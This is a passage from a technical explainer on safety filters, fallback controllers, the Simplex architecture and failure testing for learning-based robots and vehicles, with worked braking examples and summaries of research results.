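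For the car on a straight road, the calculation would only give the stopping distance again. It is more useful for machines whose best escape isn't obvious, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six dimensions. A drone has twelve, counting its position, velocity, angles and rates of rotation.

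Above that limit, developers train a neural network to approximate *V* and lose the guarantee. Oh and colleagues compared two filters that use such networks on a simulated car in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, which provides more than 40 observations and no equations of motion. One filter relied on the network's estimate of *V*. It allowed some violations, but fewer than training without a filter. The other filter simulated the proposed command followed by the learned fallback, and accepted the command only if the car came to a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second filter presumably predicted the car's motion with the same simulator that moved the car, which is impossible with a real machine.

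*Safety with Agency* (2025) combines reachability and barrier functions in a filter for human racing drivers that is meant to change their steering and pedal commands as little as possible.

### Planning an escape at every step

A predictive safety filter looks for one escape plan from the current state instead of computing the recoverable set. Finding a plan proves that the state is recoverable. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) describe the procedure in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*.

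1. Search for a sequence of *N* commands whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one. Every predicted state and command must stay within its limits, and the last state must lie in a terminal set that a simple controller can keep safe.
2. If such a plan exists, send its first command and store the rest.
3. If none exists, steer to the terminal set within the steps that remain of the last valid plan.
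4. When no steps remain, hand over to the simple controller, which by then has the machine where it needs it.

The third step matters because the search can fail even if the previous search succeeded. A stored plan could also be used when the search runs out of time.

In the braking example, this filter acts later than the barrier function. At 30 metres it lets the car hold its speed, since 29 metres will remain after one step of 0.05 seconds and the car needs only 25 to stop. It allows this until about 26 metres remain, then requires almost full braking. That gives the policy more freedom, but a small error in the distance is enough to cause a crash.

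The plan must be long enough to reach the terminal set. A stop from 20 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds, or 50 steps. If the terminal set is "standing still" and the plan has only 20 steps, the filter finds no valid plan at that speed, even on an empty road. A larger terminal set, such as all states with a positive stopping margin, allows shorter plans.

Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow for uncertainty in a model learned from data. The real state then lies somewhere in a tube around the predicted path. The tube widens with every step, so the filter tightens the limits by the tube's width. The plan must also avoid regions where the model is too uncertain. The filter guarantees that the machine stays within its limits with a chosen probability, provided that the model's stated uncertainty is right. They illustrated the method on a simulated pendulum.

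The main drawback is that the filter must run a full optimisation at every step. A filter can also keep a machine within every limit but still let it behave badly, for instance by swinging from one limit to the other. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, add conditions that make the machine settle, and demonstrate them on a driver-assistance task. Caution is most limiting where performance depends on operating close to the limits, which is why *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) tests its filter on racing cars.

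### Relying on one known manoeuvre

Backup-based filters avoid searching for an escape manoeuvre by fixing one beforehand, for example "change to the empty lane" or "drive into the side pocket and wait". The filter only has to simulate that manoeuvre to check whether it would work. Kim and colleagues compare three versions.

- A backup barrier function uses the smallest margin along the simulated manoeuvre as its *h*, and changes the command just enough to keep it from falling too fast.
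- Model predictive shielding simulates the main controller for one time step and the manoeuvre after that. If the whole path is safe, the command passes. If not, the manoeuvre starts.
- Gatekeeper simulates the same kind of path but tries many switching times, up to a set horizon. The command passes if any of these paths is safe.

In one simulated test, a robot had to travel along a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge was a pocket in the side wall. In the other test, a car drove along a clear lane beside a slower-moving hazard and could escape into an empty lane further over. Both tests used conventional controllers instead of learned ones, and the figures are averages over five trials.

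| Filter | Commands left unchanged, corridor | Robot reached its goal | Commands left unchanged, road | Computing time per step, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms in parallel |

With the first two filters, the robot retreated to its pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never finished. Both filters evaluate a command by whether the escape would work almost immediately, even when continuing would be safe. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then left, because the filter had found a later moment when an escape would work again. On the road, the first two filters commanded unnecessary lane changes.

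Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, but its extra freedom depends on accurately predicting what the main controller will do for up to ten seconds. For a learned controller that reads camera images, this means predicting the images too. Gatekeeper may also accept a path on which the robot has no escape for the next few seconds, during which an obstacle that moves differently from the forecast could hit it. Model predictive shielding needs only the next command and always has an escape one step away.

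All three inherit the weaknesses of the manoeuvre. A poor manoeuvre has a small recoverable set, so the filter interrupts the controller in situations that a better one could handle. A filter that switches between controllers also needs a rule for handing control back, or it may switch back and forth several times a second.

The choice of filter mostly depends on what engineers can supply. The guarantees in the table hold only if the model of the machine is right.

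| Filter | What engineers must supply | Work at each step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A function *h* that takes account of the actuators' limits | One formula or a small optimisation | *h* stays positive |
| Reachability on a grid | A model with about six variables at most, and bounds on disturbances | Looking up a stored value | The machine stays in the viability kernel |
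| Neural reachability | A simulator to train in | Running a network | None without a further check |
| Predictive filter | A model and a terminal set | A large optimisation | Limits hold, with a chosen probability if the model is uncertain |
| Backup-based filter | A model, a manoeuvre and a terminal set | One or more simulations | The manoeuvre stays available, for gatekeeper at a planned later time |

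### Treating the training data as a limit

These filters protect the machine from physical harm. A learned controller can also drift into states unlike its training data, where its commands become unreliable. An input monitor detects this only once the controller is already in such a state. In *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, Kang (2022) proposes treating the training distribution as a constraint on future states.

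The simple version estimates how common each combination of state and command was in the data, its density *P*, and forbids rare ones. This has the same flaw as checking only the next state for collisions, since a familiar state can lead inevitably to unfamiliar ones. Kang's Lyapunov density model corrects for this with a rule that a program applies again and again:

G(s, a) ← max( −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′) ).

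Here *s* is the state, *a* is the command, *f* gives the next state and *a*′ is the next command. *G* starts as −log *P*, which is high for rare combinations of state and command, and rises wherever even the best next command leads somewhere rarer. Its final value measures how rare the rarest situation is that the machine must pass through if it chooses the best possible commands.

Suppose a combination has a density of 0.1, but every command after it leads to densities of 0.001 or less. Its −log *P* is 2.3 and its *G* at least 6.9. With a cut-off density of 0.01, the limit is 4.6, so the simple version allows the command and the density model forbids it.

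The cut-off needs tuning. In a simulated task, a one-legged hopping robot fell over when the cut-off was too low, stood still when it was too high, and hopped to its target at values in between. The method performed better than simple density limits on several tasks, including a lunar lander and simulated blood-sugar control. But a program has to learn *G* from the same data as the controller, so *G* can also be wrong in unfamiliar places. Kang reports that a weaker guarantee still holds despite such errors, depending on their size.

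The method can't replace physical limits or traffic rules, because a forbidden command can be common in the training data. It also can't prevent external changes such as fog, because no command to the car can avoid them.

### Does a filter cost performance?

Developers must decide whether to switch the filter on during training or add it afterwards. Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that training with a filter need not reduce final performance, although many had expected it to hold learning back by keeping the policy from exploring. A controller that trains and operates behind the same filter can learn a policy that achieves as much reward as the best policy that never breaks a limit.

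The highest reward any policy can earn with a perfect filter equals the highest reward a safe policy can earn without one. A perfect filter never changes a safe command, so the best safe policy earns the same reward with or without it. The filter turns any other policy's commands into safe behaviour, which can't earn more than the best safe policy.

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that corrects every unsafe command and leaves every safe one alone. It also assumes that every training run starts in the safe set, here the viability kernel. The physics and the reward must not change over time, the reward must be bounded, and the learning algorithm must be one that converges.

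The first assumption is the hardest to meet. The barrier function with a decay rate of 1 does not meet it, because at 30 metres it requires hard braking even though the car could coast for a few more metres and still stop in time. The theorem doesn't quantify how much reward the controller loses by braking earlier than necessary. It also applies only to the end of training, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

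Their experiments support the theorem in the two tasks tested, reaching a goal among pillars and circling close to a wall. In both, the filtered policies earned at least as much reward as policies trained without a filter. In the second task, the filter that simulated an escape also made training much faster, probably because the policy spent less time hitting the wall.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the result to contests between two players who both use only safe commands. They tested it on four-legged robots that try to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The policy trained with a filter won 76.5% of its simulated games, compared with 56.0% for the best of eight alternatives. Adding the same filter to four other policies after training made them safer, in one case by 22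 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second game, with an attacker and a defender, one policy's win rate fell from 68% to 46% when the filter was added.

The filter in these tests was a neural approximation, and the policy that trained with it still broke a safety rule in about 10% of games between evenly matched players. On a real robot with a human opponent, it broke a rule in three of 20 rounds, which was better overall than the alternatives but unacceptable for a hard constraint.

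### How a policy learns behind a filter

Like a shield, a filter keeps interrupting a policy that trained without it. The machine can then chatter as the policy repeatedly pushes towards a limit and the filter pushes back. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tried to prevent this for a small drone flying a figure of eight inside a space slightly too small for the figure. They made three changes to training: the predictive filter corrected every command, the policy received a penalty that grew with the square of the correction, and each run began in a state from which the filter could find a way to safety.

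In simulation, with the filter on during testing, the drone scored 214 out of 250 with all three changes and 200 with ordinary training. The best ordinary policy, trained with a tuned penalty for violations, reached 210, so the performance gain was small. The commands were also smoother. The main difference was during training, when the share of steps that broke a limit fell from 82.8% to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the filter's limits were deliberately softened. Each training step took about five times as long, but the policy needed far fewer steps to reach a good score. On a real drone, the score rose from 264 to 316 out of 375, although an ordinary policy trained with a violation penalty reached 312.

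The penalty also solves a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. At 30 metres from the obstacle, the filter turns every proposal from full throttle to moderate braking into braking at 6 m/s². These proposals all have the same result and earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn that moderate braking was nearly right. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that learning can stall completely if this happens across much of the command range early in training. The penalty is larger for full throttle than for moderate braking, which gives the policy a direction in which to improve.

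Even with a filter, some problems can remain early in training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a drifting car strayed so far from its path that early runs ended prematurely, despite heavy corrections. Later, the policy proposed safer paths and the filter corrected them less. Overall, training was faster with the filter than without it.

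### Removing the filter after training

Some developers want to use a filter only in training. Yang and colleagues argue that a walking robot has too little computing power and too noisy an estimate of its own position to run a filter reliably. Their method combines a barrier filter with a reward for commands that need no correction. They tested it on a simple navigation task with 1,000 random layouts.

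| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not given | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not given | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone did worse once the filter was removed than a policy that had never had one. The safety reward prevented most of this decline, and by itself it was almost as good as the reward and filter combined. The filter's contribution was clearer when the robot's movements were noisy, with 91.7% for the combination and 87.6% for the reward alone. Yang and colleagues also used their method on a humanoid robot, which then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without a filter.

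The drone policies depended on the filter in a similar way. With a moderate penalty for corrections, the score fell from 214 to 31 when the experimenters removed the filter. With a penalty ten times as large, the average score did not fall, but the drone still broke its limits.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with ten random starting points for each set-up. They found that policies sometimes came to depend on the filter, partly by chance. In a two-dimensional docking task, policies trained with one type of filter succeeded in 92% of attempts with it and 34% without it. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. The most reliable training method used no filter and penalised violations instead.

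That last result seems to contradict the others because Hamilton and colleagues judged their policies mainly on performance without a filter. If the filter will stay on, the evidence favours training with it and penalising corrections. If it has to be removed, a well-designed penalty matters more than training with the filter, and the finished policy isn't guaranteed to meet the constraints. Even the best policy in the navigation task failed in 73 of 1,000 layouts without its filter, so a machine with a hard constraint should keep the filter on. Engineers can adjust the filter's margins during operation, for instance by widening them when the policy's confidence is low.

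## Choosing a response when an input is rejected

When a monitor rejects an input, the machine still needs a command, and a car that receives 20 commands a second needs one within 50 milliseconds. Engineers therefore have to decide beforehand what the machine will do. Hodge and colleagues treat this decision as part of deployment. The deployment plan should define the immediate action and how staff will assess the alert and fix its cause.

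| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | The gap is short and the situation changes slowly | The command becomes more wrong with time |
| Use a substitute measurement | Another sensor provides the same quantity | It may be less accurate or fail for the same reason |
| Slow down | The controller probably still works, or a decision needs more time | It doesn't correct a wrong direction |
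| Switch to a fallback controller | The machine is in the recoverable set and its state is known | Performance is lower |
| Stop | There is room to stop, and standing still is safe | Other machines or people may depend on it moving |
| Hand over to a person | The person is alert and has enough time | The person may not respond |

Holding the last command works for a few missing frames. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second loses its camera image at the end of a bend with a radius of 200 metres. If it holds its last steering command while the road straightens, it is 4 centimetres off course after 0.2 seconds and 1 metre off after one second. The program therefore needs a time limit for holding a command. In a cooling plant, where temperatures change slowly, the limit could be several minutes.

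A substitute measurement should come from a sensor that fails for different reasons than the original. A second camera behind the same muddy windscreen, for example, adds little. If radar replaces the camera's distance estimate and the radar's error is 1.5 metres larger, the safety filter should add 1.5 metres to its margin. The learned controller may not be able to use the substitute at all. A policy trained on images can't take a radar distance in their place, although the filter and the fallback can.

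Slowing down shortens the distance the controller needs to stop, which leaves more room for every later step. A car that needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second needs only 6.25 metres from 10 metres per second. But if the policy keeps steering towards a wall, a lower speed only delays the collision.

Handing over to a person can work in a cooling plant, where an operator may have ten minutes to read the alarm and decide, but it is often too slow for a vehicle. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, a car moving at 72 km/h travels 100 metres. The person may also be unable to respond. In the F-16 incident that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the student pilot was unconscious while the cockpit warnings sounded and the instructor called three times over the radio. A fallback should therefore keep the machine safe until the person has taken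 control.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the usual way to organise a switch to a fallback. It combines a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simpler verified controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path on a pavement two metres wide. A reinforcement-learning policy normally drives, and a geometric path-following controller takes over when necessary.

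At each step, the decision module predicts where the policy's command would take the robot. It switches to the fallback if that state is outside the region where the fallback can stabilise the robot and keep it within its limits. Both conditions are needed because a robot can return to its path reliably and still hit an obstacle as it swings back and forth on the way. Jäger and colleagues report that in simulation the combination stayed safe and performed about as well as established controllers.

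The module must switch before the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable set, because it only checks at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution, which is to shrink the set by a margin based on the fastest possible change and the length of a time step. The car in the earlier example can brake at 8 m/s², and *h* is the distance it would have left over after an emergency stop. If the car can accelerate at up to 4 m/s², then at 20 metres per second and full throttle, *h* falls by 30 metres every second, or 1.5 metres in a step of 0.05 seconds. The module should therefore switch as soon as *h* is below 1.5 metres. The margin must be larger still to cover the delay before the brakes respond.

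*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a framework for programming safe robots, switches to the fallback if the robot could leave the safe set within two checking periods. If it checked only one period ahead, it could approve a state from which the robot reaches the boundary just as the next check takes place, leaving the fallback no time to act.

An input monitor can raise an alarm even when the machine is far from any limit, so a rejected input has to be a separate reason to switch to the fallback. The decision module then needs to know the machine's state from a source other than the rejected input, or the fallback itself can do harm. For example, Hobbs and colleagues explain that the F-16's automatic recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if the navigation system failed. The recovery therefore stays off when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

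### Returning control without switching back and forth

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it has taken over. This is safe if the fallback is safe, but a single false alarm then prevents the neural network from being used for the rest of the trip. Phan and colleagues propose returning control to the network and retraining it during operation so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals.

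The simplest rule returns control as soon as the reason for the switch has gone, but this can cause chatter, which is rapid switching back and forth. Suppose the module switches the car to full braking when *h* falls below 1.5 metres. Under full braking, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so *h* stays almost constant, just below the threshold. A few centimetres of sensor noise can then switch full braking off and on several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such switching can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make the ride unpleasant.

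A stricter condition for returning than for switching prevents this. Desai and colleagues return control only inside a smaller "safer" set. In the example, the car could switch below 1.5 metres but return only above 5. Jäger and colleagues use a minimum dwell time instead, which gives the fallback time to stabilise the robot. If *x*′ is the predicted next state, *S* the fallback's safe region, *t_s* the time of the switch and *T_d* the dwell time, the policy may drive only if

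x′ ∈ S and t ≥ t_s + T_d.

The two rules work well together. After rejecting an input, the program should also require several accepted inputs in a row before it returns control, since a single normal frame can fall between two corrupted ones.

A return condition can also be impossible to meet. If the obstacle is a slower car that drives off, *h* rises above 5 metres and the policy takes over again. If it is a fallen tree, the car stops with about 1.5 metres to spare and the condition is never met, so engineers need another rule, such as one that plans a new route or calls a person. Hobbs and colleagues list other release conditions, including a fixed time and approval by an operator. The F-16's recovery ends as soon as the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground.

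Some machines cannot tolerate even one abrupt switch between controllers. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) mentions pacemakers as an example, and proposes sending a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and changing the weights gradually. However, the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the policy steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

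### The time budget

An alarm helps only if the car has enough distance left to carry out the response. To stop, it needs its braking distance plus the distance it travels between the first suspicious frame and when the brakes respond.

Suppose the monitor takes 0.15 seconds to collect three suspicious frames and 0.05 seconds to process them, the decision module takes 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres during this half-second delay. If it needs another 25 metres to stop, whatever triggers the alarm must be at least 35 metres ahead when the delay begins.

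| Speed | Travel during the delay | Braking distance | Warning needed | Warning needed with half the braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 6.25 m | 11.25 m | 17.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 25 m | 35 m | 60 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 56.25 m | 71.25 m | 127.5 m |

The same calculation also gives the maximum safe speed for a given sensor range. If fog limits the sensors to 30 metres, the car can drive at no more than about 18 metres per second on a dry road, and it has to slow to that speed before an obstacle appears. If the monitor waits longer to reduce false alarms, less of the 30 metres is left for braking.

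A system can also act too early, and people switch off systems that interrupt them without need. For the F-16, engineers used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable. They decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

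### When stopping is dangerous

A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 metres per second can be hit from behind. A following driver travelling at the same speed, with equally good brakes and a one-second reaction time, needs a gap of at least 20 metres to avoid a collision. If the alarm came from a blurred image and radar shows a clear road ahead, gentle braking is much safer. Stopping on a level crossing or in a tunnel can be worse than continuing for another hundred metres, and stopped robotaxis have blocked ambulances.

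Some machines can't stop safely. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a fixed-wing aircraft, which can fly a holding circle instead, and a spacecraft, which can move to a safe orbit. A walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall. A cooling plant can stop its chillers, but the servers will keep producing heat, so its fallback has to be another working controller.

Even a well-tested fallback can be wrong at a particular moment. The requirements for the F-16's automatic recovery system rank "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The recovery must not start during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for it. Engineers can store such conditions as interlocks, but each interlock needs an alternative response, or the machine will have no response when the fallback is blocked.

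Simultaneous dangers can also require different manoeuvres. If an aircraft near the ground is about to hit another aircraft, diving would avoid that collision but send it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe two designs for handling such conflicts. An integrated system looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it is expensive to develop. A modular system deals with the most urgent danger first. It is easier to verify, but it can break a less important limit, such as the edge of a permitted flying area.

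A fallback can keep a vehicle safe but still prevent it from completing its trip. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or run out of its budget for the trip. Their fallback kept to the lane and reduced speed. With a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, the car completed 44% of 108 trips, the same share as without a monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete the trip raised this to 73%.

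Timing explains much of the difference. Another monitor checked the trip's rules only in the current state. It recognised 41% of the faults and triggered the fallback about 30 times per trip, compared with about five for the predictive monitor, but the success rate stayed at 44% because it often intervened too late for the trip to succeed.

### Letting confidence set the filter's caution

When an input is only slightly unusual, the filter can become more cautious instead of switching to a fallback, which would be a drastic response. Borquez and Fisac (2026) tested this with simulated racing cars in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*.

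Their policy converts laser scans into steering and speed commands. It was trained on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners and tested on three with sharper corners, including its first right turns. The filter simulates three escape manoeuvres: braking with the wheels straight, at full left and at full right. Its margin is the clearance along the best of these, and its barrier condition lets the car lose at most a fraction γ of that margin in one step. With a margin of one metre, a cautious γ of 0.08 allows a loss of 8 centimetres, and a permissive γ of 0.55 allows 55 centimetres.

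An autoencoder trained on the policy's scans supplies the confidence score. The worse it reconstructs a scan, the further the program lowers γ from 0.55 towards 0.08.

The filter assumes a friction coefficient of 1.05. In half of the tests, the experimenters lowered the real coefficient to 0.6 and left the filter unchanged, so its predictions overestimated the available grip. They ran each method for 60 laps at each friction level.

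| Method | Crashes, normal friction | Lap time, normal friction | Crashes, low friction | Lap time, low friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | None completed |
| Cautious filter, γ = 0.08 | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive filter, γ = 0.55 | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted filter | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

At normal friction, every filter prevented all crashes, and the adjusted filter was about as fast as the permissive one. At low friction, the permissive filter also ran out of time on two laps. The adjusted filter completed all 60 laps and was half a second faster than the cautious filter.

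The confidence score contained no information about friction, because a laser scan of a corner is the same whether the corner is slippery or dry. It helped because the sharp corners, where the car most needed grip, were also unfamiliar to the policy. The score fell there because of the track's shape, so the filter became cautious where relying on its friction estimate was most dangerous.

This method would fail on a patch of ice in a familiar, gentle corner. The scan would look normal, so confidence would stay high and the filter would remain permissive when it should be strict. The method would also fail if the policy made its worst mistakes on familiar inputs. A harmless new barrier beside the track could lower confidence and slow the car unnecessarily. A second monitor that compares the car's predicted and actual motion could provide some of the missing information about friction.

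At normal friction, every setting of the filter is safe while its model is right, so safety does not depend on the confidence score. The evidence for low friction is much weaker. Borquez and Fisac call their results preliminary, and they tested one policy on three tracks in simulation. Even if the laps were independent, no crashes in 60 laps would be compatible with a crash rate of about 5%. The cautious filter had no crashes either, so the measured benefit over it is half a second per lap, or about 2%.

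### Using language models to choose a fallback

A monitor can detect that a scene is unusual without identifying what is unusual about it. For a delivery drone, a keyboard on the ground and another drone on its landing pad may both be unusual, but only the second requires it to land elsewhere. Large language models can use general knowledge to tell such cases apart, but they take seconds to respond.

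*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, which divides the work between a fast model and a slow one.

1. An object detector turns the camera image into a short description, such as "drone on the red box".
2. A small language model converts the description into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the program compares it with embeddings from normal flights. If none is similar enough, it raises an alarm.
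3. A large language model receives the description and either lets the drone continue or picks one of several prepared fallbacks.
4. While the drone waits for the answer, a planner chooses only movements that keep all the fallbacks it offered within reach. This usually means slowing down.

The fourth step raised the success rate in 500 simulated scenarios. AESOP always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and one that started planning only after the danger was known succeeded in 15%.

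The 100% figure measures only whether the drone reached the chosen place, and that choice can be wrong. In a separate test on written descriptions of air taxi scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 82% and 28%.

The better model was also much slower. On the drone's hardware, the object detector and the small language model together took about 0.05 seconds. A query over the internet took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 with GPT-4, while the simulation had assumed at most 1.5. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the drone travels about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds, 8 in 3.1 seconds and 47 in 18.9 seconds. Newer models may be faster, but the guarantee requires an upper limit on the delay, which an average doesn't provide. The drone also needs a default fallback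 in case no answer arrives in time, and Sinha and colleagues leave that fallback to future work.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that avoids most of the wait for slow models by querying them before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing places in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs. Another model lists what could go wrong in the area, for example "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS stores the answers and uses descriptions of safe scenes to calibrate a threshold for each danger. It treats a description as unsafe if it is closer to a danger than nearly all the safe descriptions are. This lets it accept a ladder but avoid a person standing on one.

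| Step | Average time | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Find landing places | 5.8 s | In advance |
| List possible dangers | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model | In advance |
| Calibrate the thresholds | 3.9 to 5.4 s | In advance |
| Check a place for danger | 0.011 s | After the alarm |
| Plan a path | 1.28 s | After the alarm |

The remaining 1.3 seconds are acceptable for a drone that can hover. A car at 20 metres per second would travel 26 metres in that time, so it would need a simpler response, such as braking gently in its lane, until the plan was ready.

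In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and followed a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of cases. It failed in the rest because every roof had something dangerous on it. A planner based on AESOP avoided collisions but not other dangers, so it went too close to fire engines and to people at a rooftop party. A third planner kept four metres away from every object, harmless or not, and often found no path.

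The danger check was less consistent. With the best embedding model for each data set, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe scenes) was 0.97 for boats, 0.90 for cars and 0.90 for a walking robot on a building site. But the best model for boats scored 0.73 for the robot, and the best model for the robot scored 0.72 for boats. To choose a model, engineers would need labelled scenes from their own machine, including dangerous ones, which are hard to collect. On the building site, the best version of FORTRESS recognised 82% of the unsafe scenes. OpenAI's o4-mini, when prompted directly about each scene, recognised all the unsafe scenes, but it took 2.7 seconds per answer and rejected 30% of the safe ones.

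Stored answers can also go out of date. A roof that was empty ten seconds ago may now have people on it, so in the simulation the drone reran object detection on the way and changed its destination if necessary. Engineers still have to write the general strategies, such as "land on an empty flat roof", by hand. Ganai and colleagues tested only stationary destinations and left moving ones, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic, to future work.

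## Testing the whole system and finding failures its parts share

A monitor, a filter and a fallback can each pass their own tests and still fail together, because they often depend on the same camera, map or speed reading. Engineers therefore also have to test the complete system and look for single faults that disable several safeguards at once.

### Why two checks can be little better than one

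Suppose a monitor and a safety filter each miss 5% of hazards, and either one can stop the car. A hazard gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of hazards, or one in 400. If a shared cause makes them always miss the same hazards, the second check adds nothing, and together they miss 5%, or one in 20.

Real systems usually lie somewhere in between. For two checks with the same miss rate *p*,

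P(both miss) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 0.25% to 1.2%, nearly five times as much.

Such a correlation often comes from a small group of situations. Suppose 4% of hazards appear in thick fog, where neither check works. If each check independently misses about 1% of the other hazards, each misses about 5% overall, and both miss just over 4%. Improving both checks in clear weather would hardly change that last figure.

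To measure the correlation, engineers can run both checks on the same hazards and count how many both miss. If each check misses 10 out of 200 hazards, independent checks would share 0.5 misses on average, and three or more in only about 1% of such tests. Three shared misses are therefore strong evidence of a common cause. But if all 200 hazards appeared in clear weather, the test could not reveal a problem with fog.

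### How one wrong reading gets past every safeguard

If the speed sensor on the car that can brake at 8 m/s² reads 10% low, every component receives a speed of 18 m/s when the car is travelling at 20 m/s.

- The filter calculates a stopping distance of 20.25 metres instead of 25, so its margin is 4.75 metres too large.
- The decision module switches to full braking when the calculated margin falls to 1.5 metres. The true margin is then −3.25 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second (26 km/h) even if the brakes respond at once.
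- The monitor compares changes in speed with predicted changes. Under full braking, the speed should fall by 0.4 m/s between commands, and the sensor shows a fall of 0.36. If the prediction error normally has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the difference is 0.4 standard deviations. That is less than the slack of 0.5, so the cumulative sum does not build up.

Each of the three components would pass a test on its own. Given a correct speed reading, the filter and the decision module stop the car in time, and the monitor detects larger deviations. A radar could reveal the fault: at constant speed, it would measure a stationary obstacle coming 20 metres closer in one second, while the speed sensor's reading implies only 18.

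Engineers can look for such dependencies by listing what each safeguard needs in order to work.

| Shared item | What can fail together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Policy, input monitor, obstacle detection | Measure distance with radar or a laser as well |
| State estimate | Filter, prediction monitor, fallback | Calculate a second estimate from other sensors |
| Map | ODD check, route, traffic rules in the filter | Compare the map with the signs and lanes the car detects |
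| Clock | Age checks, all predictions of motion | Add a second clock |
| Training data | Policy, learned detectors, every network in an ensemble | Add checks with stated rules, and test with data from other places |
| Computer or power supply | Everything that runs on it | Run the fallback on a separate unit |

The shared item can also be inside a neural network. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews learned models that predict the results of a machine's actions. In some designs, one model both predicts the future and scores possible actions. Its predictions and scores can be wrong together because they come from the same data and internal values. The paper also describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time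 to stop.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a possible example in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives the car while a person supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust.

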